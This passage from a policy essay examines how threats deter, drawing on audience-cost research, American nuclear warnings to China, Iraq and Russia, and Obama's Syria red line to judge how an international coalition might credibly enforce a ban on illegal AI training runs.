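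Voters can also hold a leader to a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that a public that values consistency should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, and their experiment found that it does. A president who publicly assured countries that he would not attack them if they passed their inspections would therefore lose some public support by breaking his word, which would give those countries a little more reason to believe him.

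### What leaders do in real crises

Surveys show the threat and the failure to carry it out on the same screen, which Snyder and Borghard suspect makes the contradiction much more obvious than real news coverage would. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) adds that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their answers may have little to do with the country's reputation abroad. This dislike would still bind a leader who feared losing votes, but less tightly, because voters who only want consistency may accept any respectable explanation.

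Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, its leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished him for backing down. When voters did punish weakness, they had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. The clearest ultimatum they studied came in the Suez crisis of 1956, and they judge that the public did not punish Britain's retreat. Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned in January 1957, but he gave ill health as the reason.

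An older case shows how easily a hawkish public can be mistaken for an audience cost. In 1898 a French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, which Britain regarded as its own sphere. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, seemed to tie his hands by publishing his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and France eventually withdrew. But the British public was already furious about the expedition when he published it, and hardliners in his cabinet were already pressing him to stand firm. Britain also had a far stronger navy.

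Leaders seem to avoid committing themselves to specific actions. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment its maker didn't already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of particular military measures. Ambiguity let leaders test how much an opponent cared before deciding whether to fight. They could also claim later that the opponent's action wasn't quite the kind they had meant, or that some token gesture had fulfilled the threat. Even Barack Obama's 2012 warning to Syria about chemical weapons didn't say what he would do.

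Fearon acknowledged in 1997 that, contrary to his model, leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down. He suggested several reasons for the ambiguity, including that a hawkish ally might treat a firm threat as permission to start a fight. This would be a danger under MIRI's draft, which lets any party act alone.

Snyder and Diesing found that when leaders did issue a plain ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. A specific threat can therefore be good evidence of a leader's intentions even if it did nothing to create them. A list of measures in a treaty would be weaker evidence than a threat a leader chooses to make during a crisis, because negotiators would have agreed on the list years earlier and it would be there whether or not the current leader meant it.

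The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and reached a conclusion much like Snyder and Borghard's. A statistical analysis, *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, reached the opposite conclusion. It used a model of crisis bargaining to estimate both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. It found audience costs under several types of government, larger ones in democracies, and some so large that a leader might prefer war to concessions.

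Both findings could be right, since a strong penalty might rarely be observed if leaders were careful to avoid it. But the statistical estimate depends on leaders behaving roughly as the model assumes, and the historical record suggests that they prefer to keep their options open. Audience costs are probably real but smaller and easier to escape than the surveys imply.

These effects may be even smaller for a treaty, because the theory is about threats that leaders make during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard exclude commitments made well in advance, reasoning that a crisis shows those commitments have failed to deter. To get the effect that Trager and Vavreck measured, the leaders of a ban's enforcers would probably have to repeat the threat publicly, in their own words, after inspectors reported a violation.

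### Public threats and specific threats

Most of the research is about whether a threat is public, which is easy to confuse with whether it is specific. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced on television that the navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, which was both public and specific. George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait "will not stand" was public but vague. Chamberlain's letter to Hitler was private when he sent it, but much clearer than Bush's statement.

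A private threat is less credible than a public one because it involves little audience cost: voters can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard. But Shuhei Kurizaki argued in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work just as well. The target has an audience too, so a private threat is easier to obey because giving in is less humiliating.

Suppose a ruler expects to gain 10 from an illegal training run, and a response from the coalition would inflict a loss of 40 without taking away the gain. If the coalition threatens him publicly, he sees a 50% chance that it will respond, so defiance leaves him 10 worse off on average. Giving in would leave him 12 worse off because he would lose face, so he defies the coalition. If the coalition threatens him privately, he sees only a 30% chance of a response. Defiance then leaves him 2 worse off on average, while giving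 in leaves him no worse off, so he gives in.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Public and private threats both made the country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats were only slightly more effective. If foreign leaders judge threats in the same way, a coalition would lose little credibility by delivering the details of its threats privately.

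A violator can back down more easily from a specific threat if it is made privately. If the coalition told only him exactly what it would do, he could cancel the training run and blame faulty chips. This weakens one argument for vagueness, which is that a violator can back down more easily when nobody has published what will happen to him.

In *Statements of Resolve* (2017), a study of American presidents, Roseanne McManus found that firm public statements work mainly when the president is visibly able to follow through, which takes domestic political support as well as military power. Kenneth Schultz had earlier found that democratic leaders rarely make irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy. A foreign government may therefore believe such a threat more because it sees a united country than because the leader fears the embarrassment of backing down.

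On this view, an American president might best make a compute ban credible by getting it through the Senate. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and such a vote would give North Korea more reason to believe the threat than a strongly worded article would. The present Congress is unlikely to pass even the Sanders and Casar bill, which gives North Korea reason to doubt it.

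### Who would pay under a treaty?

Most of this research assumes one leader and one public, but an international ban would involve many of both. If North Korea ran an illegal cluster and nobody stopped it, the American president and China's leader could each say they had been waiting for the other to act, and the leader of a smaller member country could blame them both.

In *Allies do not back down*, Isernia, Martini and Olmastroni tested how much allies' behaviour matters, with 3,084 people in France, Germany, Italy and Britain. Respondents read that a country had invaded its neighbour and that their own government had promised either to stay out or to push the invaders back. Their government then did nothing. The broken threat raised disapproval by 32 percentage points in Britain, 17 in Germany, 12 in France and 8 in Italy.

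Some respondents also read that other European allies had decided to join the military intervention, while others read that the allies had decided not to. In France, the government lost 23 points for backing down when the allies took part and about zero when they did not. In Britain, it lost 38 points when they took part and 26 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In Germany and Italy, the allies' decision made no real difference.

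The French result suggests that a coalition could fail if every government expects the others to do nothing, because each would then lose little by doing nothing itself. It also suggests that one government could bring others in by acting first, because they would then lose more by staying out. But each government in the experiment had made its own threat. Leaders might each be blamed less for breaking a joint promise that none of them had made in person.

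Audience costs are also harder to count on in China, which would lead the enforcement with the United States, because Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. Autocrats can still face these costs if powerful colleagues can join forces against them, and some statistical work finds that most autocracies generate them at least as well as democracies do. But the risk of punishment makes a threat more credible only if foreigners can see that risk, and outsiders know very little about what senior Chinese officials would hold against Xi Jinping. Snyder and Borghard also doubt that authoritarian rulers interpret even democratic politics the way the theory requires.

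Leaders would also find it easier to avoid blame as time passed. A ban might be in force for ten years before anyone seriously tested it, and the president who then had to respond might have campaigned against joining it. If he didn't carry out the threat, voters could hardly accuse him of breaking his own promise.

The members could make blame harder to avoid by stating in the text what each country would do. In a case like North Korea's, China could promise to cut oil deliveries within 30 days of an adverse inspection report, and the United States could promise to penalize any company that had supplied the chips. Each leader could announce his country's share at home, and after 30 days everyone would know who had failed to act.

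Governments would probably resist such an arrangement because it would make their threats hard to abandon, which is also why it might work. It would suit restrictions on oil and chips much better than airstrikes, because few governments would volunteer in advance to carry out a strike, and the one that did would find it hardest to reconsider if the strike no longer made sense.

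## What nuclear declaratory policy shows

Nuclear powers have to decide how much to say publicly about when they would use their weapons. Strategists call these statements declaratory policy. It is hard to tell which statements have deterred anyone, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a threat that worked looks the same as a threat against something the target never meant to do. But three American warnings, from 1954, 1991 and 2022, differed enough in their wording to be worth comparing.

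### Massive retaliation

On 12 January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would no longer try to match communist armies wherever they chose to attack. It had just fought that way for three years in Korea, where about 36,000 Americans died. Instead, it would rely mainly on "massive retaliatory power" and would retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

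In the speech, Dulles didn't define the aggression he had in mind and left open how and where the United States would respond, though people remember the speech as a promise to answer any attack with nuclear bombs. Many listeners thought he meant that a local attack in Asia could lead to the bombing of Moscow or Beijing. He spent the spring correcting them, and wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that April that massive retaliation would not suit every case.

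The political scientist William Kaufmann set out the main criticism later that year in *The Requirements of Deterrence*. The United States had fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had since tested a thermonuclear device, so a nuclear war might soon destroy American cities. An opponent who took something small could reasonably expect the United States not to retaliate. The president would then have to choose between a nuclear war over a minor matter and a public retreat.

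By the earlier formula, though, such a threat can deter an attacker even if he thinks it is very unlikely to be carried out. If he would gain 1 from an encroachment and lose 1,000 from retaliation, a chance of retaliation just above one in a thousand is enough to deter him. Kaufmann's criticism still holds, because an attacker can take small steps and may think the chance of nuclear war over any one of them is zero.

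Both sides could cite events from the next fifteen months. China armed and advised the Vietnamese forces besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu, but it did not send its own army into Indochina, as Dulles had warned it not to. The garrison fell in May, and the United States did not intervene. In September Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy, a small island that the Nationalists on Taiwan held, and in January 1955 Chinese troops captured another island, Yijiangshan. Eisenhower said in March that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet", and in April China offered talks.

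So the threat did not stop the small steps, and it may have helped to stop a larger one. But China also lacked the ships to invade Taiwan, and its leaders had their own diplomatic reasons for calming the crisis. They had also decided that January to build their own bomb, partly because of American nuclear threats.

### The warning to Iraq

On 9 January 1991, six days before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. The White House published the letter three days later. The accompanying statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's letter (1991) explained that news agencies had been quoting from a version that wasn't final.

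Bush wrote that he wanted to "eliminate any uncertainty or ambiguity" about what the United States was prepared to do, but the threat he then made was one of the more ambiguous of the period. He wrote that the United States would "not tolerate" a chemical or biological attack or the destruction of Kuwait's oil industry, and would hold Saddam "directly responsible" for terrorism against any coalition country. If Iraq did any of these things, Americans would demand "the strongest possible response", and Iraq would "pay a terrible price".

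The acts Bush forbade were fairly clear. A burning oil well is easy to recognize, although terrorism is easier to deny. The threatened response could have been almost anything, and Bush threatened the same one for every act on the list.

Baker was more specific in person, telling Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as liberate Kuwait. He never mentioned nuclear weapons but later wrote that he had "deliberately left the impression" that they were possible. But Bush had ruled them out at Camp David on 24 December, even in response to a chemical or biological attack. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, reconstructed this account from the memoirs of Baker, Bush and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser. Bush and Scowcroft wrote that they left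 the matter open in public because they saw no point in undermining whatever deterrence it offered.

Iraq then set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. None of the 43 missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities carried a chemical or biological warhead, and it used no such weapons against coalition troops. Bush ended the ground war after a hundred hours without marching on Baghdad.

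Iraqi officials later said that the American warning had worked. General Wafic al-Samarrai, who had run military intelligence, said he and others told Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Aziz and other officials told United Nations inspectors much the same in 1995. Sagan gives several reasons to treat these accounts with caution. By 1995 it suited Saddam to look like a victim of nuclear threats, especially to Arab governments, and it was less embarrassing to say he had held back to spare Iraqis a nuclear holocaust than to say he had feared for his own position. Bush had also threatened the same severe retaliation for three offences, and Iraq had committed two of them.

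Records that American forces captured in 2003 mostly weaken the officials' story. In a recording from mid-January 1991, days after the Geneva meeting, Saddam told his commanders to have chemical and biological warheads ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities". Asked when they should fire, he said only if Iraq was obliged to and there was "a great necessity". Benjamin Buch and Sagan, who quote the recording in *New information reveals why Saddam Hussein never used chemical weapons* (Foreign Policy, 2013), think he was saving the weapons to deter a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad. Golov's *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013) similarly concludes that Saddam planned to strike Israel under certain conditions, which never arose, and that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minor part. Golov also cautions that Saddam had told his staff not to document such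 programmes and had set up a committee to erase the records.

It isn't certain that Saddam received the warning. Aziz refused to carry the letter to Baghdad, and Bush (1991) said in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* that Iraq's ambassador in Washington had refused it too. After his capture, Saddam told interrogators that he hadn't known Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. But Baker said in an interview, quoted by the blog Isegoria in *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War*, that Saddam had recalled the substance of the warning when asked about chemical weapons.

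If Saddam did receive it, he may have expected the punishment whatever he did. The historian David Palkki, in a talk summarized in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, said Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons just because he had invaded Kuwait. Iraq rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed its best troops. Saddam had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. In the earlier notation, *a* (the chance of suffering the loss despite complying) was high, and a threat adds little when the target expects punishment even if it complies. Palkki still thought deterrence had succeeded, through a mixture of causes rather than any one policy.

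Threatening the same penalty for every offence created another problem. If Saddam had believed the letter, he would have expected the penalty once the wells were burning, and would have had no further reason to hold back his chemical weapons. He held them back anyway, which suggests that he was following his own ranking of the offences, or Baker's. A threat can give someone who has already committed one offence a reason not to commit a worse one only if the worse offence brings a worse response. A compute ban would have the same problem if it threatened the same "grave consequences" for hiding a few hundred chips as for training a superintelligence.

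After the ceasefire, Iraq probably also crossed the remaining line, the one against using chemical weapons. Its helicopters dropped nerve-gas bombs on Shia rebels around Karbala in March 1991, although most of the bombs seem to have failed. Baker had spoken of attacks on American forces, but Bush's letter did not limit its warning to such attacks. One participant later said that the Iraqis had decided against using mustard gas because the coalition would probably have found out. This single account is weak evidence, but it suggests that fear of detection, rather than the wording of any threat, kept them from using it.

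Buch and Sagan add that Saddam, like the Americans, believed his own threat had worked. The Americans had stopped short of Baghdad even after he burned the oil fields, so he concluded that his chemical and biological weapons had deterred them.

### Sagan's commitment trap

Baker named the American approach "calculated ambiguity", and the Clinton administration kept it. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry said the government chose "not to specify in detail" how it would answer a chemical attack, but that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming". Sagan objected that even a threat this vague can push a president into a nuclear strike he would otherwise have rejected.

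In his account, an adversary decides whether to believe an American threat by considering how much the United States has at stake, what harm it would suffer in return, how tough its leader generally is, and whether the world would accept the response as legitimate. The adversary can judge all of these before anyone says anything, and a sensible one won't revise those judgments because of a president's speech, since a bluffing president would make the same speech. The speech changes only how much the president's reputation would suffer if he didn't follow through.

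A nuclear threat deters because it makes a nuclear response more likely. Sagan writes that a deterrent threat "creates a commitment" as well as reflecting one. The added commitment would do no harm if the threat always worked, but when it fails, the president faces both the attack and a new pressure, created only by what he or his officials said, to respond with nuclear weapons.

A nuclear threat can make a chemical attack less likely but nuclear use more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the threat there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack and a 5% chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5%. If the threat halves the chance of attack to 5% but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 40%, the chance of nuclear use rises to 2%. In every hundred such crises, the threat would on average prevent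 five chemical attacks and cause 1.5 more nuclear strikes, so it does more harm than good if a nuclear strike is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a chemical attack.

Sagan thinks the strikes would be very bad, because the first nuclear attack since 1945 would encourage many other countries to build nuclear weapons. He also thinks that believable threats can fail. A threat may come after the enemy has already decided to attack, or the enemy may hope to escape the threatened response by keeping the attack small. The enemy may also expect that nobody will trace the attack, or may even want the Americans to blame someone else.

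Vague threats also raise the risk of an accidental attack. In 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that his commanders had orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. An enemy has more reason to give such orders the more he fears a nuclear strike of unknown size and timing. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had been nuclear, and an Iraqi missile officer could have wondered the same.

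Sagan's strongest evidence that words can bind a president is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He didn't know that Moscow had already decided to send them. When he learned in October that they were there, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He explained that doing nothing had become dangerous because he had said he wouldn't allow the missiles.

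This is strong evidence that a vague threat can rule out doing nothing, although Kennedy had other reasons to act, including a congressional election in November. It is weaker evidence that a vague threat limits the choice of response. Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion before choosing a naval quarantine, and nobody could accuse him of breaking his word. On 22 October he made a much more exact threat. He said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". If a Soviet officer had fired one without orders, Kennedy would have had far less room to choose his response than his September wording left him.

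### The defence of calculated ambiguity

Supporters of calculated ambiguity wanted the president to be as free to choose a response as Kennedy was in September. The United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, so it couldn't respond in kind to an attack with them, and supporters thought the possibility of a nuclear response was the strongest deterrent left. If the president didn't promise one, he could wait until an attack happened to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

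Sagan answers that a threat which leaves the president free to do nothing is no more frightening than no threat at all. In *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, a later exchange about his article, he wrote that both the benefit and the trap arise whether leaders state the threat "ambiguously or clearly". He seems right that vague threats have both effects, but his argument doesn't establish how large they are. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, a president who had said he "will not tolerate" an invasion lost less approval by backing down than one who had promised military protection. A vague threat may therefore provide some deterrence with a somewhat smaller commitment.

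The 1991 warning supports the case for vague threats. Bush used almost the same words, "will not tolerate", about the destruction of the oil fields. Iraq burned them, and he did not feel obliged to overthrow Saddam or use nuclear weapons. Voters didn't seem to mind, since his approval rating reached 89% that spring. Winning the war no doubt helped, but so did the fact that he had never said what the "terrible price" he threatened would be.

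Sagan has two practical replies. One is that Bush's unfulfilled threat made the next vague threat less believable. After Bush, Scowcroft and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they never meant to use nuclear weapons, a later president who hinted at using them would have to be blunter to be believed, so ambiguity may work best the first time.

Governments also can't keep their threats vague. During the Gulf War a Marine general told a reporter that the reply to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made it up. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American nuclear forces, told reporters that policy now "says nuclear weapons will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. A coalition enforcing a compute ban would have generals and spokesmen from several governments, and any of them could make a vague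 policy specific on television.

Sagan wanted the United States to stop hinting at a nuclear response and promise a "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional one, rather than make its threats vaguer. A president would be willing to order conventional retaliation, so being committed to it would do less harm. He admitted that this would give up some deterrence. He later went further in *The Case for No First Use*, arguing for a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan 2023), he still proposed replacing calculated ambiguity.

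In a no-first-use pledge, a government specifies exactly what it will not do and leaves every other response open. The enforcers of a compute ban could similarly announce that they would never use nuclear weapons or attack cities to enforce the limit, without saying whether they would choose sanctions, sabotage or an air strike. If the target believed them, this would rule out the most alarming interpretation of an open-ended threat.

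### How targets misread vague threats

The effect of a vague threat depends on how the target interprets it, and *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) describes cases in which the threat did not register with the target. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on a secret alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Neither government appears to have reacted. During a crisis in 1987 a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if the country's existence were in danger. The journalist spent several weeks looking for the highest bidder for the story, so the warning arrived late.

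Some statements can be read in too many ways. In January 2018, Trump tweeted that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's "and my Button works!" He may have been boasting, hinting that the United States could sabotage North Korean missiles, or saying nothing in particular. A nervous government could have acted on any of these readings. Perkovich concludes that a leader who is serious about a threat should make it clearly.

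Even reassurance can fail in this way. In September 1969, after months of border fighting and Soviet hints about using nuclear weapons, the Soviet premier flew to Beijing to propose talks. Some Chinese leaders suspected that the offer was cover for a surprise invasion.

Vague threats also lose their effect when repeated. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one episode amounted to a serious threat, and worries that people who hear constant alarms will ignore a real one. To identify serious threats, he asks whether the person who can order a launch made the statement, whether it contained a clear demand, whether the state's losses had reached the point at which it says it would use nuclear weapons, and whether the state had to act at once. He also gives great weight to physical preparations, such as moving warheads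 out of storage.

Perkovich mostly studies what senders do and doesn't try to measure how often targets misunderstand. His cases show that misunderstandings happen, but they can't show that exact threats work better. China's warning in 1950 was clear enough and still failed. The Geneva letter, however, fits his pattern well. It was carefully drafted, yet two decades later people were still disputing what it meant and even whether it had arrived.

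### The warning to Russia

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region and pressed them around Kherson. On 21 September Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." According to Perkovich, American intelligence agencies told President Joe Biden that the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon was up to 50% if its lines collapsed and it risked losing Crimea. Their estimate drew on intercepted military communications as well as the speech.

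Four days later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on television that any use of nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and that the administration had explained in more detail in private what that would mean. Sullivan made it very clear what would trigger a response, but the public could only guess what the response would be. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, suggested that NATO would destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine and its Black Sea fleet with conventional weapons.

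Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what the private messages contained. The journalist Bob Woodward's book *War* describes a call in October in which Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, told his Russian counterpart that the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. If that call was typical, then even in private the United States indicated the general direction of its response more than any specific action.

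American officials avoided hinting at a nuclear response, though some commentators thought only an explicit nuclear threat would deter Putin. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* objected that if such a threat failed, Biden would have to carry it out or lose all credibility. The officials' vague public wording left him free to choose a conventional response, but it would have been hard for him to do nothing.

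Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. On 27 October Putin denied ever threatening to, and in November Russian forces withdrew from the city of Kherson. The American warning may have influenced him. But a nuclear weapon might not have helped much against scattered Ukrainian units, and using one would have angered China and India, whose trade Russia needed. That November the G20 leaders declared in Bali that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible", and Putin and other Russians cited the likelihood of international condemnation when they denied making threats. The conditions in the American estimate also never arose, since the withdrawal from Kherson was orderly and Russia kept Crimea.

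On 30 September Putin declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia. Ukraine then recaptured the city of Kherson, which by his account was an attack on Russian territory, and he took no nuclear action. He could let this loss pass because he had never said which losses would trigger a nuclear response. But doing so showed Ukraine and its supporters that his threat did not cover at least some of the territory he claimed.

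### Forbidding construction instead of use

The United States warned Iraq and Russia against using certain weapons, while a compute ban would forbid building something. This difference changes how serious the drawbacks of threatening a vague response are.

A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, so d, the chance of detection, was close to 1 in 2022. Putin was uncertain only about how the United States would respond. A ruler hiding a training run can also hope that nobody finds it. In the earlier example, where monitors caught only a quarter of violations, deterrence required the ruler to believe that a response was at least 80% likely. A vague threat is much less likely to convince him of that.

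The enforcers would have an advantage over Bush and Biden because stopping an unfinished project prevents the harm. A leader would therefore have a reason to act even if he had never promised to. Reputation matters so much in Sagan's argument because punishing a chemical or nuclear attack can't undo it. We can reuse the same invented numbers, with a violation now meaning an illegal ASI project and the response meaning an air strike that stops it. The threat then does more good than harm unless the strike is more than about 4.3 times as bad as letting the project finish, compared with 3.3 in the nuclear case. Anyone who thinks a finished ASI might kill everyone will put the strike far below that. But if someone has already copied the model elsewhere, the strike won't stop the project, and the leader is back in Sagan's trap of using force to protect his reputation.

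Cuba in 1962 is a closer match, because Kennedy's September warning was against deploying missiles. The warning came too late, as one about compute might if a project had already begun in secret. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to ship the missiles home in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the missiles on the decks of the departing ships. The surrender of a trained model would be harder to verify, because a government could hand over the chips and still keep a copy of the model.

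In 1996 the United States also tried to stop Libya from building what US intelligence agencies suspected was a chemical weapons plant inside a mountain near Tarhunah. Perry said that the United States would not allow it. In April one of his assistants, Harold Smith, apparently speaking without permission, said that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the site and that the B-61 bomb would be "the nuclear weapon of choice". The threat named both the target and the weapon, but about two weeks later the Pentagon announced that it was not considering a nuclear attack on the plant. Libya maintained that the tunnels were part of a water project.

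## What the chemical-weapons red line in Syria shows

In August 2012 Syria was in the second year of a civil war, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, held one of the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons. President Barack Obama warned him not to use them. Assad used them anyway, the United States did not bomb him, and a few weeks later he agreed to give them up. People have since cited the episode to show both that leaders shouldn't make threats they won't carry out and that threats can disarm a dictator.

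Syria is a closer match for a compute limit than the nuclear cases are in one respect, which is that violations can vary in size. A nuclear explosion either happens or it doesn't, but Assad could use a little gas or a lot, just as a state can hide a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand.

### "A whole bunch"

Obama made the threat at a press briefing on 20 August 2012, when a reporter asked whether he might use the military to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus". Moments later he warned of "enormous consequences" if the United States saw any movement or use of the weapons. Moving or firing a single gas shell would cross the line in the second version but not in the first.

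The other parts of the threat were vaguer still. Obama set no standard of evidence beyond "seeing" the weapons. He did not say how the United States would respond, though he mentioned contingency plans and said that he had not ordered military action "at this point". He also gave Assad little assurance that the United States would stop calling for his removal if he obeyed, because earlier in the same answer he had said that Assad needed to step down.

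In *Deterrence Warning Messages*, a guide written for NATO, Michaels (2025) doubts that Obama meant to issue a public warning. Obama could have included one in his prepared remarks but didn't, and he may only have been revealing that American officials had already warned Syria in private. His administration began looking for a legal basis for military action only afterwards, which suggests that any plans were at an early stage. Michaels observes that leaders often word their red lines vaguely because they haven't decided what they would do. If that was true of Obama, his vagueness was not calculated, unlike Baker's toward Iraq.

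In December 2012 Obama made part of the threat more specific. He called the use of chemical weapons "totally unacceptable" and told Assad that "there will be consequences and you will be held accountable", in remarks that the American Foreign Policy Council quotes. This wording covered any use, however small. It left out movement, which helped Obama because the Pentagon had said in September that Syria had moved some of its weapons, apparently to keep them safe. He still did not say what the consequences would be.

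### From the first small attacks to Ghouta

Reports of small gas attacks began that winter. On 19 March 2013 an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, killed about 25 people, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. In late April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. Obama asked for more investigation. A week later Brookings' *Mr. Obama, Don’t Draw That Line* said the ultimatum now looked like "cheap talk".

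On 13 June the administration announced that it was highly confident that Assad's forces had used sarin, and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. In response it promised the rebels more military support, which the CIA then supplied in secret. Obama could therefore say that Assad had faced consequences. But Assad's enemies were already getting weapons from several countries, so he could hardly have recognized a few more as a penalty for using gas. Schelling's complaint about the Marshall Plan officials applies here, because they had also threatened a penalty that nobody could have measured.

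On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. United Nations inspectors were already in the capital to investigate the earlier attacks. Obama said on 30 August that the regime had killed "well over 1,000 people, including hundreds of children" (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2013). The British and French governments could confirm only a few hundred deaths, but the attack was large even by their counts.

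The United States, Britain and France had tried to coordinate their warnings but had not agreed on what to do if the warnings failed. On 28 August Obama told American public television that he had "no interest" in an open-ended conflict (Bellantoni 2013, *President Argues Case for Action in Syria*). The next day the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against the British government's motion on military action, and Prime Minister David Cameron said he would respect the result. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for authority. French aircraft had been preparing to attack that night, but President François Hollande was unwilling to act alone and called them off. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, call the American handling "bungled" whether or not the policy was wise, and say it needlessly harmed relations with France.

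Obama had little domestic support for a strike. At the G20 summit in St Petersburg in early September, he compared it to a hypothetical intervention in Rwanda in 1994, which he thought "probably wouldn't poll real well" either (Time, *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*). Audience costs can hardly have pushed him to strike, since most American voters wanted him to drop the threat.

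### The disarmament deal

At a press conference in London on 9 September, a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wasn't about to do it. This was the first time the United States had publicly told Assad how he could avoid an attack. Obama and Vladimir Putin had discussed a similar idea at the G20, and Russia took up Kerry's remark within hours.

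Five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after refusing for twenty years. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, began work in October.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. It missed the early deadlines for shipping them out, but the last shipment left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. An American ship neutralized about 600 tonnes at sea, and companies in several countries destroyed most of the rest. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that contractors had destroyed everything Syria had declared.

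Syria's declaration was incomplete, and inspectors kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in it for the next decade. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme. Assad had originally declared about two dozen.

### Chlorine, sarin and two rounds of air strikes

Assad's forces were dropping chlorine on rebel towns by April 2014, while ships were still collecting the declared stock. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, such as purifying water, so Syria could legally keep it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded in 2016 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on three towns in 2014 and 2015. Obama did not respond with force, but his administration imposed sanctions on 18 Syrian officials in January 2017.

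Sarin attacks resumed in the spring of 2017. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin at Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March. The joint team found the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April that killed more than 80 people. On 7 April local time, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the aircraft had come from. Donald Trump, president since January, had made no specific threat beforehand.

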